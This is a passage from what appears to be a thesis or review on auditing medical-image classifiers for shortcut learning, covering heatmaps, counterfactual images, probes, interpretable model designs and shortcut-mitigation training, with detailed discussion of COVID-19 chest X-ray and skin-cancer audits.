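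Some methods go back to the pixels and calculate ∂S/∂x for each pixel value x. This gives finer detail, but it can miss an important pixel if the network is already so certain that a small change makes no difference. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a reference image x₀, such as a black square, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real image:

contribution of a pixel = (x − x₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x₀ + t(x − x₀))/∂x dt

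The contributions of all the pixels add up to the difference in S between the two images. An auditor can also avoid using gradients by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how far the score falls.

### Altering the image

If a heatmap highlights a corner of a chest X-ray, the classifier may have responded to a marker, the darkness of the background or the position of the patient's shoulder. A counterfactual image can narrow this down. It is an altered copy of a scan that the classifier labels differently from the original, so the label must depend on something that differs between the two images. An auditor can make one by hand, for example by painting over a marker, but has to guess what to change. A generative model, a network that produces images, can find changes that nobody thought of.

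Many of these models are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training the two together makes the generator's images more realistic. A CycleGAN has two generators. For COVID-19, one would make films of uninfected patients look like films of infected patients, and the other would do the reverse. Training also penalises the generators if a film is changed after passing through both, which discourages needless alterations.

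A CycleGAN learns from two groups of films without using the classifier. The changes it makes to an image show how the groups differ, but the classifier may rely on only some of those differences. The method Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration instead trains a generator to change the score of the classifier under audit. According to *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), the original version of this method could also alter features that had no effect on the score, so an auditor might have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on them.

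### What a network encodes and what it uses

An auditor can also use a probe to check what information the network encodes. The auditor keeps the network's weights fixed and collects z, the list of numbers the network passes to its final layer for each image. The auditor then trains a new final layer to predict something else from z, such as the type of scanner. If the new layer succeeds, the network encodes the scanner type.

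The classifier may still not use that information. Its own final layer calculates w · z + b, and the weights w may ignore whatever in z reveals the scanner. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) proposes a way to check. If v is the list of weights that the probe learned, the method measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

cos = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

A value far from zero suggests that the classifier and the probe rely on some of the same information, and a value near zero suggests that they don't. Before comparing the weights, the method discards directions in which z hardly varies between images.

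In the paper, the researchers tried this on a network that identifies the fetal body part in an ultrasound image. A probe could identify the scanner from the frozen network with an AUC of 0.914, but the cosines between the scanner weights and the classifier's weights were close to zero. The researchers then removed images so that most images of each body part came from a single scanner, and trained new networks. Accuracy on the test images barely changed, but the cosines rose. They rose much more in networks also trained to identify the scanner, so it is less certain how well the method would detect a shortcut in an ordinary classifier.

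Low cosines do not prove that a classifier is safe. According to the paper, the classifier could still do badly on a new scanner whose images show the anatomy differently. Also, the probe's weights point in the direction that best separates the scanners, which may not be the direction in which a change of scanner moves z. A more direct test would be to scan the same patients on two machines and compare the classifier's scores.

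It is easy to mistake information that a network encodes for information that it uses. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied 144 attention heads in a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention heads determine how much information to take from each patch. When they gave the network 200 chest X-rays, one head gave the top left corner, where text often appears, at least twice as much attention as the centre in 62% of the films. After they replaced the corner with texture like its surroundings, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those films and hardly changed in the others.

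Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off the same head in a transformer that had gone on to learn chest diagnoses. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the films with corner attention and 5.2% of the rest. Switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information about the text, so removing a few heads has no specific effect. But the figures would look the same if the network encoded the text without using it for diagnosis. One could test this by changing the text and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

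### The COVID-19 classifiers

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did this kind of experiment in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), the best-known audit of medical image classifiers. Early in the pandemic, several teams had reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the label.

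DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical data set from two sources. The COVID-19 films came from a collection of 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the films of uninfected patients came from the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection. For comparison, they assembled a second data set from Valencia, Spain, with 1,596 films of infected patients from several hospitals and 96,270 older films from one hospital. They expected fewer shortcuts in this set because all the films came from one region. They trained networks of CheXNet's design on each data set and tested them on both. The thesis gives the AUCs.

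| Training data | Held-out films from the same data set | Films from the other data set |
|---|---|---|
| Web and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The network trained on the web and NIH films scored 0.492 above guessing on its own held-out films and 0.26 above guessing on films from Valencia, so it lost about half of its advantage. The Valencia network lost about 60%, although its films came from a single region. Nine other designs, including three built or adapted for COVID-19, also did much worse on films from other sources.

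Something other than shortcuts could also have caused the loss. Published figures tend to show obvious disease, whereas many of the infected patients in Valencia may have had lungs that looked normal. To test this, the researchers counted a Valencia film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the loss remained. It also remained when they used simpler networks.

They then made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images. Some highlighted the lungs, where the disease should appear. Others highlighted places where radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19: the markers for left and right, arrows from the published figures, the edges of the image or the diaphragm.

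The team also trained CycleGANs to turn infected films into uninfected ones and the reverse. The generators made the lungs whiter or darker, as real disease would, but they also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. A CycleGAN learns from the films alone, without using the classifiers, so the researchers checked whether these changes affected the classifiers' answers. The classifiers reliably gave the opposite answer for the altered films. The alterations therefore included most of what the classifiers used, though the classifiers may not have used all of them.

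Finally, the researchers edited films by hand. They swapped the markers between an infected patient's film and an uninfected patient's film. In another uninfected patient's film, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where infected patients' shoulders tended to appear. The network's outputs were log odds, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability it assigned to COVID-19. The table converts them to probabilities.

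| Change to the film | Log odds before and after | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, given the other film's marker | 10.00, 4.37 | 99.995%, 98.8% |
| Uninfected, given the other film's marker | −13.86, −0.01 | one in a million, 50% |
| Uninfected, shoulders moved to the corners | −11.24, −4.77 | one in 76,000, 0.8% |

A marker raised the classifier's estimate of an uninfected patient's chance of having COVID-19 from almost zero to about 50%. As a control, the researchers made similar changes with up to 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, and very few changed the output as much. They confirmed both effects on a random sample of films.

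These edits showed that the markers affected the scores, but the markers were not the only reason for the poor results on outside films. The team cropped every film to its center, which removed the markers, and retrained the networks, but the AUC on outside films did not improve. The networks had probably switched to other differences between the sources, such as image brightness or the size of the lungs relative to the frame.

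Better data helped more. The researchers trained another network on infected and uninfected patients from the same Valencia hospitals over the same period. The AUC on the web and NIH films rose from 0.70 to 0.80, even though this data set was about a twentieth the size of the earlier Valencia one. The new network's heatmaps also concentrated more on the lungs, although they still highlighted some shortcuts.

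### Whether to require an explanation before use

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that nobody should use a classifier on patients until explanation methods have shown what it relies on. But their own outside tests had already shown that the classifiers they studied were unfit for use. A regulator could have rejected them for the drop from 0.992 to 0.76 without seeing a heatmap. The explanation methods suggested why accuracy had fallen, and the edited films proved that the suspected features mattered. These findings are useful to anyone who wants to build a better classifier.

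They have a better argument for cases where a network does well on an outside test. In both data sets, infected patients were more often men, and body position differed in a similar way between infected and uninfected patients. A network that used these differences would keep some of its accuracy on outside films without detecting disease. To check that networks could use sex as a shortcut, the researchers trained networks to predict it, and these reached AUCs above 0.95 on films from both data sets.

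This proves that a network could have used the patient's sex, but not that the COVID-19 classifiers did. Sex would also have been a weak shortcut. If 60% of infected patients and 50% of the others were men, a rule that scored every man above every woman would have an AUC of (1 + 0.6 − 0.5)/2, or 0.55. The direction of the X-ray beam is even less likely to explain success on outside films. Films taken from front to back, as portable machines usually do, were more common among infected patients in Valencia (58% against 5%) but less common in the web collection than in the NIH one (26% against 40%). If a network had learned this cue from one data set, using it on the other would have made its predictions worse. DeGrave and colleagues may be right that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of disease, but they did not measure how much came from shortcuts that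 still worked in the outside test.

The chest drains described earlier are a clearer example of a shortcut that works in every hospital. Oakden-Rayner found that shortcut by reading through a classifier's mistakes, without heatmaps. There is therefore a stronger case for investigating what a classifier uses than for requiring any particular method of explanation.

A formal requirement could also be too easy to meet. Several teams that built COVID-19 classifiers published heatmaps for one to three films and reported no problem. The developers of COVID-Net, a network designed for the task, examined three. DeGrave and colleagues trained a network of the same design on similar data, and its accuracy fell sharply on outside films. They recommend that auditors examine a large sample of films, which is slow and may need a radiologist.

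### Heatmaps for networks that have learned nothing

A regulator who required heatmaps would also need to know whether they reflect what the classifier has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several heatmap methods by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first. This erases what the network has learned, so a heatmap that reflects that learning should change completely.

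When researchers randomised the network's layers, the heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided Backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients at each step back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap however many layers were randomised. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and uses no diagnostic information. With integrated gradients, people could still recognise the outline of a bird after many layers had been randomised, even though the signs of the contributions no longer matched the originals, so someone judging the heatmap by eye could easily have thought the network was still working.

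In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The heatmaps from gradients and Grad-CAM again changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. An auditor using it might have found nothing wrong with a classifier trained on meaningless labels.

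Later work disputes how much these tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that they can fail to separate the effect of the network from that of the task, and describes modified tests in which Guided Backpropagation does as well as plain gradients. On chest X-rays, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) found that Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM both passed a randomisation test. A method passed if its heatmaps for the trained and random networks were less alike, on average, than its heatmaps for 50 random pairs of different X-rays. Chest X-rays look fairly similar to one another, which may make this an easier test than the one with photographs.

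So the evidence against Guided Backpropagation is mixed. Passing a randomisation test is only a minimum requirement, because it shows that a heatmap depends on the network's weights but not that the heatmap highlights the right region.

Another common check compares the heatmap with the area a radiologist has outlined as diseased. This is useful for software meant to locate lesions, but it can mislead in an audit. The heatmaps for the COVID-19 classifiers correctly showed that the classifiers relied on markers in the corner of the image, but they would have scored poorly in this comparison because the markers were outside the diseased area. A heatmap that always highlighted the lungs would have scored better and hidden the classifiers' reliance on the markers.

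### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Auditors rarely know in advance what a classifier may be using. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations would reveal faults that the researchers had built into classifiers. One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every training X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background.

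To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the tag to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how often its answer changed to "before puberty". They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class. They then compared the explanations for the two kinds of network.

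Heatmaps could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew about the shortcut and tested images containing it, but they were less effective for the blur. When the researchers tested only ordinary images, the explanations for faulty and normal networks were too similar to tell the networks apart reliably. This is expected for heatmaps, because they cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. DeGrave and colleagues had an easier task because most of their films contained markers.

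Heatmaps also sometimes made it look as if a normal network relied on the tag when it didn't, probably because a tag has sharp edges and stands out from its surroundings. An auditor who believed them might have rejected a sound classifier.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier for use. Some participants knew in advance which shortcuts were possible. None of the explanation methods helped the uninformed participants detect a faulty classifier. Only one method helped the informed participants, and only when the shortcut was visible. That method measures how much the classifier's answer depends on a concept the user defined with example images. The participants judged a dog-breed classifier, so radiologists looking at familiar scans might do better.

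*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It uses a common scale to compare how different methods' explanations differ between faulty and normal networks. However, a person might not notice these differences.

Newer methods analyse many heatmaps together, so nobody has to inspect them one by one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps. If a classifier relies on the lungs in most films but on the corner in some, the heatmaps highlighting the corner stand out as a separate group, even if nobody suspected the corner.

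In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) turn heatmaps into a statistical test. To find out whether a classifier uses the patient's sex as a shortcut, they compare its heatmaps with those of two other networks, one trained to detect the disease on data in which it is equally common in men and women, and the other trained to predict sex. They divide each heatmap into regions, rank the regions by importance, and take each region's median rank over all the test images. If the classifier's ranking resembles the sex network's more than expected from the balanced-data network's ranking, the classifier may be using sex.

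They tried this on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces. The results were stable when they retrained the networks, and the measures reflected how closely sex and the label went together in the training data. The test can therefore pick up a cue too subtle for people to see. But it needs a record of the cue, so it cannot detect a shortcut that nobody has thought to record. Two networks may also rely on the same region for different reasons. A classifier might use the heart because it is enlarged, and a sex predictor because men's hearts tend to be bigger.

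### Asking dermatologists to describe altered images

Heatmaps are especially uninformative for skin cancer, because the colour, texture and pattern of a mole all occupy the same place. DeGrave's thesis describes an audit that used generated images instead of heatmaps to examine five skin classifiers. Two were consumer phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The others were academic or competition systems, DeepDerm, ModelDerm and SIIM-ISIC.

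For each classifier, the researchers trained one generative model on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and another on ordinary clinical photographs. They modified the method Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration so that training discouraged alterations that did not affect the classifier's score. Each model then produced two versions of a real image, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. In one example, Scanoma scored the original 0.82, the benign version 0.08 and the malignant version 0.94.

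Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these pairs without knowing which image the classifier had called malignant, and recorded every difference they saw. In most pairs, one version of the mole was darker, usually the one called malignant. The versions called malignant also often had more colours. Dermatologists regard both features as warning signs too. ModelDerm was an exception on dermatoscope images, a type it had not seen in training.

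The classifiers also responded to the skin around the mole. Hair was usually associated with a benign answer on dermatoscope images, but sometimes with a malignant one on ordinary photographs. A pinker image moved some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant". To check the effect of colour, the researchers shifted the colour of 20,260 real images by computer. The scores moved in the directions the dermatologists' notes had indicated. DeepDerm's scores fell as the images became pinker, by up to 0.17 on average, while Scanoma's rose. A change of lighting or camera could therefore alter a diagnosis.

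The audit came close to showing what each classifier uses, in words a dermatologist can understand. But dermatologists can only record differences they can see and name. How often they recorded a feature also depended on how common and noticeable it was, so the counts do not measure its effect on the score. The researchers checked pinkness experimentally, but they had no reliable way to alter most other features one at a time. Darker skin in some of the malignant versions could have meant that a classifier responded to skin tone or to poor lighting, and these two problems would need different remedies.

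A classifier that uses sensible features is not necessarily accurate. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. None of the five performed satisfactorily on a set of diverse skin images that did not overlap with their training data. A hospital that chose the classifier that seemed most medically reasonable might have picked a less accurate one, and would still have needed a test to find out that none was good enough.

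### Splitting a network's activity into readable features

Instead of using generated images, some researchers try to interpret the numbers a network computes internally. This is difficult because a single number often changes with several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites these numbers as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given image. Its developers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing.

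Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, applied this method to Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and their written reports. At each position in the image, the autoencoder turns 2,048 numbers, x, into 16,384 features, z, and then tries to reconstruct x from z. Training minimises

loss = |x − reconstruction|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises nonzero features. Replacing the original numbers with the reconstruction lowered the AUC for detecting masses and suspicious calcium specks by less than 2%.

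Nakka then ranked the features by their average activity in mammograms with and without each abnormality. Keeping only the top ten features for each set of mammograms and setting the rest to zero almost restored the original AUC in several cases, while removing more than ten of the top features made it fall sharply. This is evidence that the model uses these features, which a probe cannot provide, but it applies to the features together rather than to each one.

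Not all of the features matched the abnormality. Nakka measured how well each feature's active region overlapped with the area radiologists had marked, on a scale from 0 to 1. For masses, four of the ten leading features scored about 0.3 and three scored zero. One feature in the calcium classifier responded to the background and stayed active whether or not there were specks. Nakka sees this as evidence that the model partly relies on irrelevant features. But a feature that is equally active with and without specks adds about the same amount to every score, so it may not help to separate the two groups. Switching off that feature alone would show whether it affects the classifier's decisions.

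Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, did something similar on a larger scale, with 909,873 CT and MRI images and two foundation models, one medical and one general. On tasks such as identifying which organs an image shows, the ten best features from the medical model kept 87.8% of its AUC of 0.907. The resulting AUC of about 0.80 preserves just under three-quarters of the original advantage over guessing. Ten features are few enough for a person to read, but a classifier using only those would be noticeably worse.

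Wesp and colleagues named each feature by showing some of the pictures that activated it most strongly to a language model that can read images, and asking what the pictures had in common. A separate run of the same model then had to choose the feature's description from five options. It chose correctly for 83 of 100 features from the general model and 70 of 100 from the medical one, compared with the 20 expected by chance. The scans showed only normal anatomy, and no clinician checked the descriptions, so the results do not show that the method can reveal how a classifier recognises disease.

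The names may also be wrong. Pictures that strongly activate a feature usually have several things in common, and the feature may respond to only one of them. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found that such pictures did not reliably show what a feature represents when the categories were very similar. They instead turned one feature up or down and converted the result back into an image to see what had changed. If turning up a feature named "calcium specks" altered the background, an auditor would know that the name was wrong.

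## Choosing a model whose reasons can be read

Developers can design a classifier from the start so that a person can read its steps, instead of trying to name the features of a finished network. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models rather than try to explain black boxes.

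### Rudin's argument

Like Babic and colleagues, Rudin objects that a post hoc explanation only imitates the black box. They asked for more testing, but Rudin would replace the black box.

Rudin argues that a model can be readable without being less accurate, contrary to the usual objection. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

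That project used records with meaningful entries, such as the age of a cable. With data of this kind, a developer can look for a short list of rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule stays on the list only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin accepts that this approach does not work for images, because a short rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a reader. Developers have to decide what "readable" means for each kind of image.

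Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate readable models exist. When data is limited, many models often have an error within a small margin of the lowest that any model achieves on that data. If these models are varied enough, at least one of them is probably readable. This is a good reason to search for a readable model, but it does not prove that one exists for a given task. In Rudin's view, having many similarly accurate models gives experts a choice, but D'Amour and colleagues saw a danger in it because classifiers with equal scores may behave differently on images from a new camera.

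Rudin suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a strict version, which would require anyone deploying a black box to prove first that no readable model has similar accuracy. Few developers could prove that, because a failed search may only mean that they did not search hard enough. Rudin's weaker, more practical proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A hospital could then see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a readable model.

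*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) compares readable models with post hoc explanations and with reliabilism, which Durán and Jongsma defend. Grote considers readable models the most promising of the three for medicine. Experiments are needed to show whether these models are accurate enough, and researchers have tried several designs on scans.

### Predicting named findings first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the grading of knee arthritis into two steps. The first part of their model, g, takes an X-ray x and predicts ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second part, f, receives only those ten numbers and predicts the grade:

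c = g(x), y = f(c)

The researchers used 36,369 knee X-rays for which radiologists had graded the findings as well as the overall severity. They trained the two parts in three ways. They could train f on the radiologists' findings, separately from g. They could train g first and then train f on its predictions. Or they could train both together, minimising

error in the grade + λ × error in the findings

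When λ is zero, the ten numbers in the middle can stand for anything, and the model is an ordinary end-to-end network. The table compares the results with those of such a network and includes a second task, identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | Knees: root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3 | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
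| Findings first, then the label | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Both together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end, without findings | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The readable models were at least as accurate as the end-to-end network on knees, but their error rate on birds was 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points higher. Knees were a favourable case because radiologists grade arthritis from these same findings, so the ten numbers contain most of what the label depends on. A model that predicted patients' pain, like the one Pierson and colleagues trained, would not have this advantage.

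Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why the extra step can even help. They analyse a simple case in which the findings and the label are both linear functions of the input plus random noise. With k findings, d input values, and noise variances σ_C² for the findings and σ_Y² for the label, they show that with enough training data

(excess error with findings) / (excess error end-to-end) ≤ [(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

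Excess error is the part of a model's error that better training could remove. With 10 findings, 1,000 input values and a label whose noise variance is four times that of the findings, the ratio is at most 1.04/5, or about 0.21. Real networks are not linear, but the formula shows that naming findings should help most when there are few of them and experts grade them more consistently than the label.

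A doctor can also correct this kind of model. If she sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the model's value for that finding, and the model will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted findings with the radiologists' own. Replacing two of the ten findings reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The simulated doctor always agreed with the recorded findings, so a real doctor would probably improve the results less.

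Named findings may also protect a model from some shortcuts. In another experiment, the researchers pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The end-to-end network misclassified 62.7% of the test photographs, compared with 48% to 50% for the readable models. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the background was a poor clue to it. This protection would fail for a finding much more common at one hospital, because g could learn to recognise the hospital.

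### Comparing a scan with stored examples

A model can also explain its decisions by showing similar cases. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model for breast masses on mammograms. The model first classifies the edge of the mass, since spikes around the edge are a typical sign of cancer, and then uses the type of edge to estimate the probability of cancer.

A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of 14 by 14 positions, with 512 numbers describing each. The model also stores 11 descriptions of this kind, each taken from a training image. Four come from sharply defined edges, three from blurred ones and four from spiky ones. For each position and each stored example, the model calculates the squared distance d between the two lists of numbers and converts it to a similarity:

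s = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The similarity is about 0.10 when d is 10 and 0.69 when d is 1, and it becomes much larger as d approaches zero. For each stored example, the model averages the nine highest similarities. It then takes weighted sums of the 11 averages to score the three types of edge and combines those three scores into a probability of cancer.

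A radiologist can look at the stored example, the part of the new mammogram that matched it, and how much the match added to the score. The model calculates its score from such matches, so the explanation cannot differ from the calculation, as a post hoc explanation can. But the radiologist still has to guess how the two patches are alike. She might assume the network matched their spikes when it matched their brightness.

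The model classified the edge correctly in 83% of 78 test images, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 92%. Barnett and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on this task compared with a black box trained on the same data. The comparison favoured the black box, because they used whichever version of it did best on the test images. Even so, 78 images are too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points. They also left out masses with obscured edges, although a clinic would still have to deal with patients who have them. These were about half of the 1,136 masses in the collection, and were excluded because obscured edges are a poor guide to whether a mass is cancer.

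The researchers first tried an earlier design from their own group, developed for photographs of birds. It had high accuracy on validation images but relied on parts of the mammogram with no medical relevance. They then had a radiologist mark the relevant part of the edge on 30 images, and added a penalty for matches outside the marked area. Both accuracy and explanations improved.

A readable design can therefore make shortcuts easier to notice, but it does not prevent them. Rudin goes further, claiming that the shortcut Zech and colleagues found would never have gone unnoticed in a readable model. That is plausible for a marker in the corner of the film, but less so for a difference in contrast or sharpness, which affects the whole image, including the lesion.

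### Mapping the tissue before making a diagnosis

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that uses two networks to analyse optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in three dimensions. The first network produces a map that assigns each part of the scan to one of 15 classes, including normal tissues, signs of disease and flaws in the image. The second network receives only this map and recommends how urgently the patient should see a specialist.

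The researchers trained the first network on 877 scans, with about three of the 128 slices in each marked by hand. They trained the second on maps of 14,884 scans, labelled with diagnoses and referral decisions. They combined five versions of each network to make the results more reliable.

On 997 new patients, the system made the wrong referral decision in 5.5% of cases. The two best retina specialists were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases when they saw only the scan. A network that went straight from the scan to the referral also had an error rate of 5.5%, so adding a readable map did not measurably increase errors.

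The system is only partly readable. An eye specialist can check whether the map shows fluid in the right place, but cannot follow how the second network gets from the map to "urgent".

The map also makes it easier to change scanners, even if nobody reads it. Different scanners produce different-looking images, but maps of the same retina should look much the same. When a hospital changes its scanner, developers therefore need to retrain only the first network. De Fauw and colleagues did this for another manufacturer's scanner and report similar referral accuracy.

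The map has to keep the details that matter for diagnosis. *The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning* reports that outlining the layers of the retina before classifying OCT scans may improve accuracy. Tracing the boundaries between layers worked better than replacing each layer with a block of colour, possibly because the blocks discarded detail inside the layers.

These studies support Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate. But they all concern tasks where specialists already knew what to look for, so they do not show that a readable model could match a network such as Mirai, which estimates cancer risk from features that nobody has identified.

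### Hidden information, cost and unnamed signs

The score for a finding can carry information about something other than the finding. Suppose g gives two knees bone-spur scores of 0.02 and 0.08, both of which a doctor would read as "no spur". If X-rays from a hospital with sicker patients tend to get the higher score, training g and f together could lead f to use the difference as a clue to the hospital, a shortcut that the name "bone spur" would hide.

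When Koh and colleagues trained both parts together with λ at only 0.01, the model's scores for the knee findings stopped matching their names in this way, and no longer agreed well with the radiologists' findings. Replacing the scores with the correct findings made the predicted grades slightly worse, so f must have relied on something other than the findings as radiologists define them. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which covers the same knee and bird tasks, also cautions that results depend heavily on λ.

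Developers can prevent f from learning such a code by training it only on the radiologists' findings. This barely changed accuracy on knees, but it raised the error on birds from 19.9% to 24.0%. Some of the advantage of training both parts together may therefore have come from information outside the named attributes. With separate training, g can still use a shortcut to predict a finding, but a radiologist can catch some of the resulting mistakes by looking for the finding on the film.

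Annotating the findings takes a lot of work. Koh and colleagues reply that a model with good findings may need fewer images. In their knee experiment, a readable model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as an end-to-end network trained on all of it. But using fewer images may not reduce the total work. An end-to-end network trained on 36,000 X-rays needs 36,000 grades, while labelling ten findings and a grade on a quarter of those X-rays would take 99,000 judgements. Annotating findings on fewer scans makes sense when scans are scarce, or when a radiologist is already examining each one and can record the findings with little extra work. The 30 marked mammograms and the three marked slices per retinal scan show that some designs need far less annotation.

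The hardest objection to answer is that f cannot use signs of disease that nobody has named. Since f receives only the findings, two patients with identical findings always get the same prediction, however different their scans are. If an unnamed feature makes one patient's knee painful and the other's not, f cannot learn to distinguish them.

Rudin replies that if a pattern is strong enough to improve a black box, a readable model might find it too. This argument is more convincing for models that compare scans with stored examples, because they can learn a useful patch before anyone has a name for it. Models that predict named findings need someone to add the new finding to the list. Koh and colleagues also mention letting some information pass directly from the scan to the label. That could recover lost accuracy, but correcting a finding would no longer have a clear effect, because the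 direct route might carry information about the same finding.

Rudin's proposal to report the accuracy of both the black box and the readable model would help a hospital choose between them. If they are equally accurate, the unnamed signs add little, and the hospital can choose the readable model without losing accuracy. If the black box does much better, including on outside scans, it may be detecting a real sign of disease, and refusing to use it could mean missing cases.

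### Training a black box to avoid a known shortcut

Developers who keep a black-box model can still try to stop it from learning a particular shortcut. This may make the model more reliable without making its reasons any easier to read.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several ways of doing this. In one experiment, networks had to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. The researchers selected the training X-rays so that fluid was paired with one sex in 95% of them, which meant the networks could use the patient's sex as a shortcut.

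The simplest remedy, rebalancing, shows the network the rare combinations of sex and disease more often. Feature disentanglement changes the network itself. It divides the numbers that the network calculates from each film into two groups, z₁ for predicting the disease and z₂ for predicting sex, and minimises

classification error + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two groups depend on each other. One choice for D is distance correlation, which is zero only if they are independent. The table gives the AUC for detecting fluid on the original test films and on films where the link between sex and fluid was reversed. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could tell the patient's sex from z₁, where 50% is guessing.

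| Training | AUC, original films | AUC, link reversed | Sex identified from z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

When the link was reversed, the ordinary network did slightly worse than guessing. Rebalancing alone recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Adding distance correlation removed more information about sex from z₁ but made no clear difference to the AUC. On retinal scans where the shortcut was an artificial image filter, the two methods together had an AUC of 0.98 with the link reversed, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone, but the results for rebalancing alone varied widely between training runs. The benefits were generally smaller when the shortcut was less closely linked to the disease.

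To use these methods, developers must identify the shortcut in advance and record whether each training image contains it. Müller and Berens also warn that controlling one shortcut does not rule out others, as DeGrave and colleagues found when they cropped the markers out of their COVID-19 films.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes a method that needs less labelling. A "teacher" network is trained on a small set of images chosen to exclude the shortcut, then used to guide a "student" trained on the larger, flawed set. The student learns from the usual labels, but training also penalises it when its predictions differ from the teacher's. The penalty applies to its final prediction and to those of small classifiers added at its intermediate layers.

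The researchers tested this on collapsed lungs in CheXpert, after adding artificial noise or a small square to every training film of one class. On films from another hospital, an ordinary network trained with the noise had an AUC of 0.46, compared with 0.73 for the student, which was about the same as a network trained on clean films. The student relied on the shortcuts much more when it copied only the teacher's final answers.

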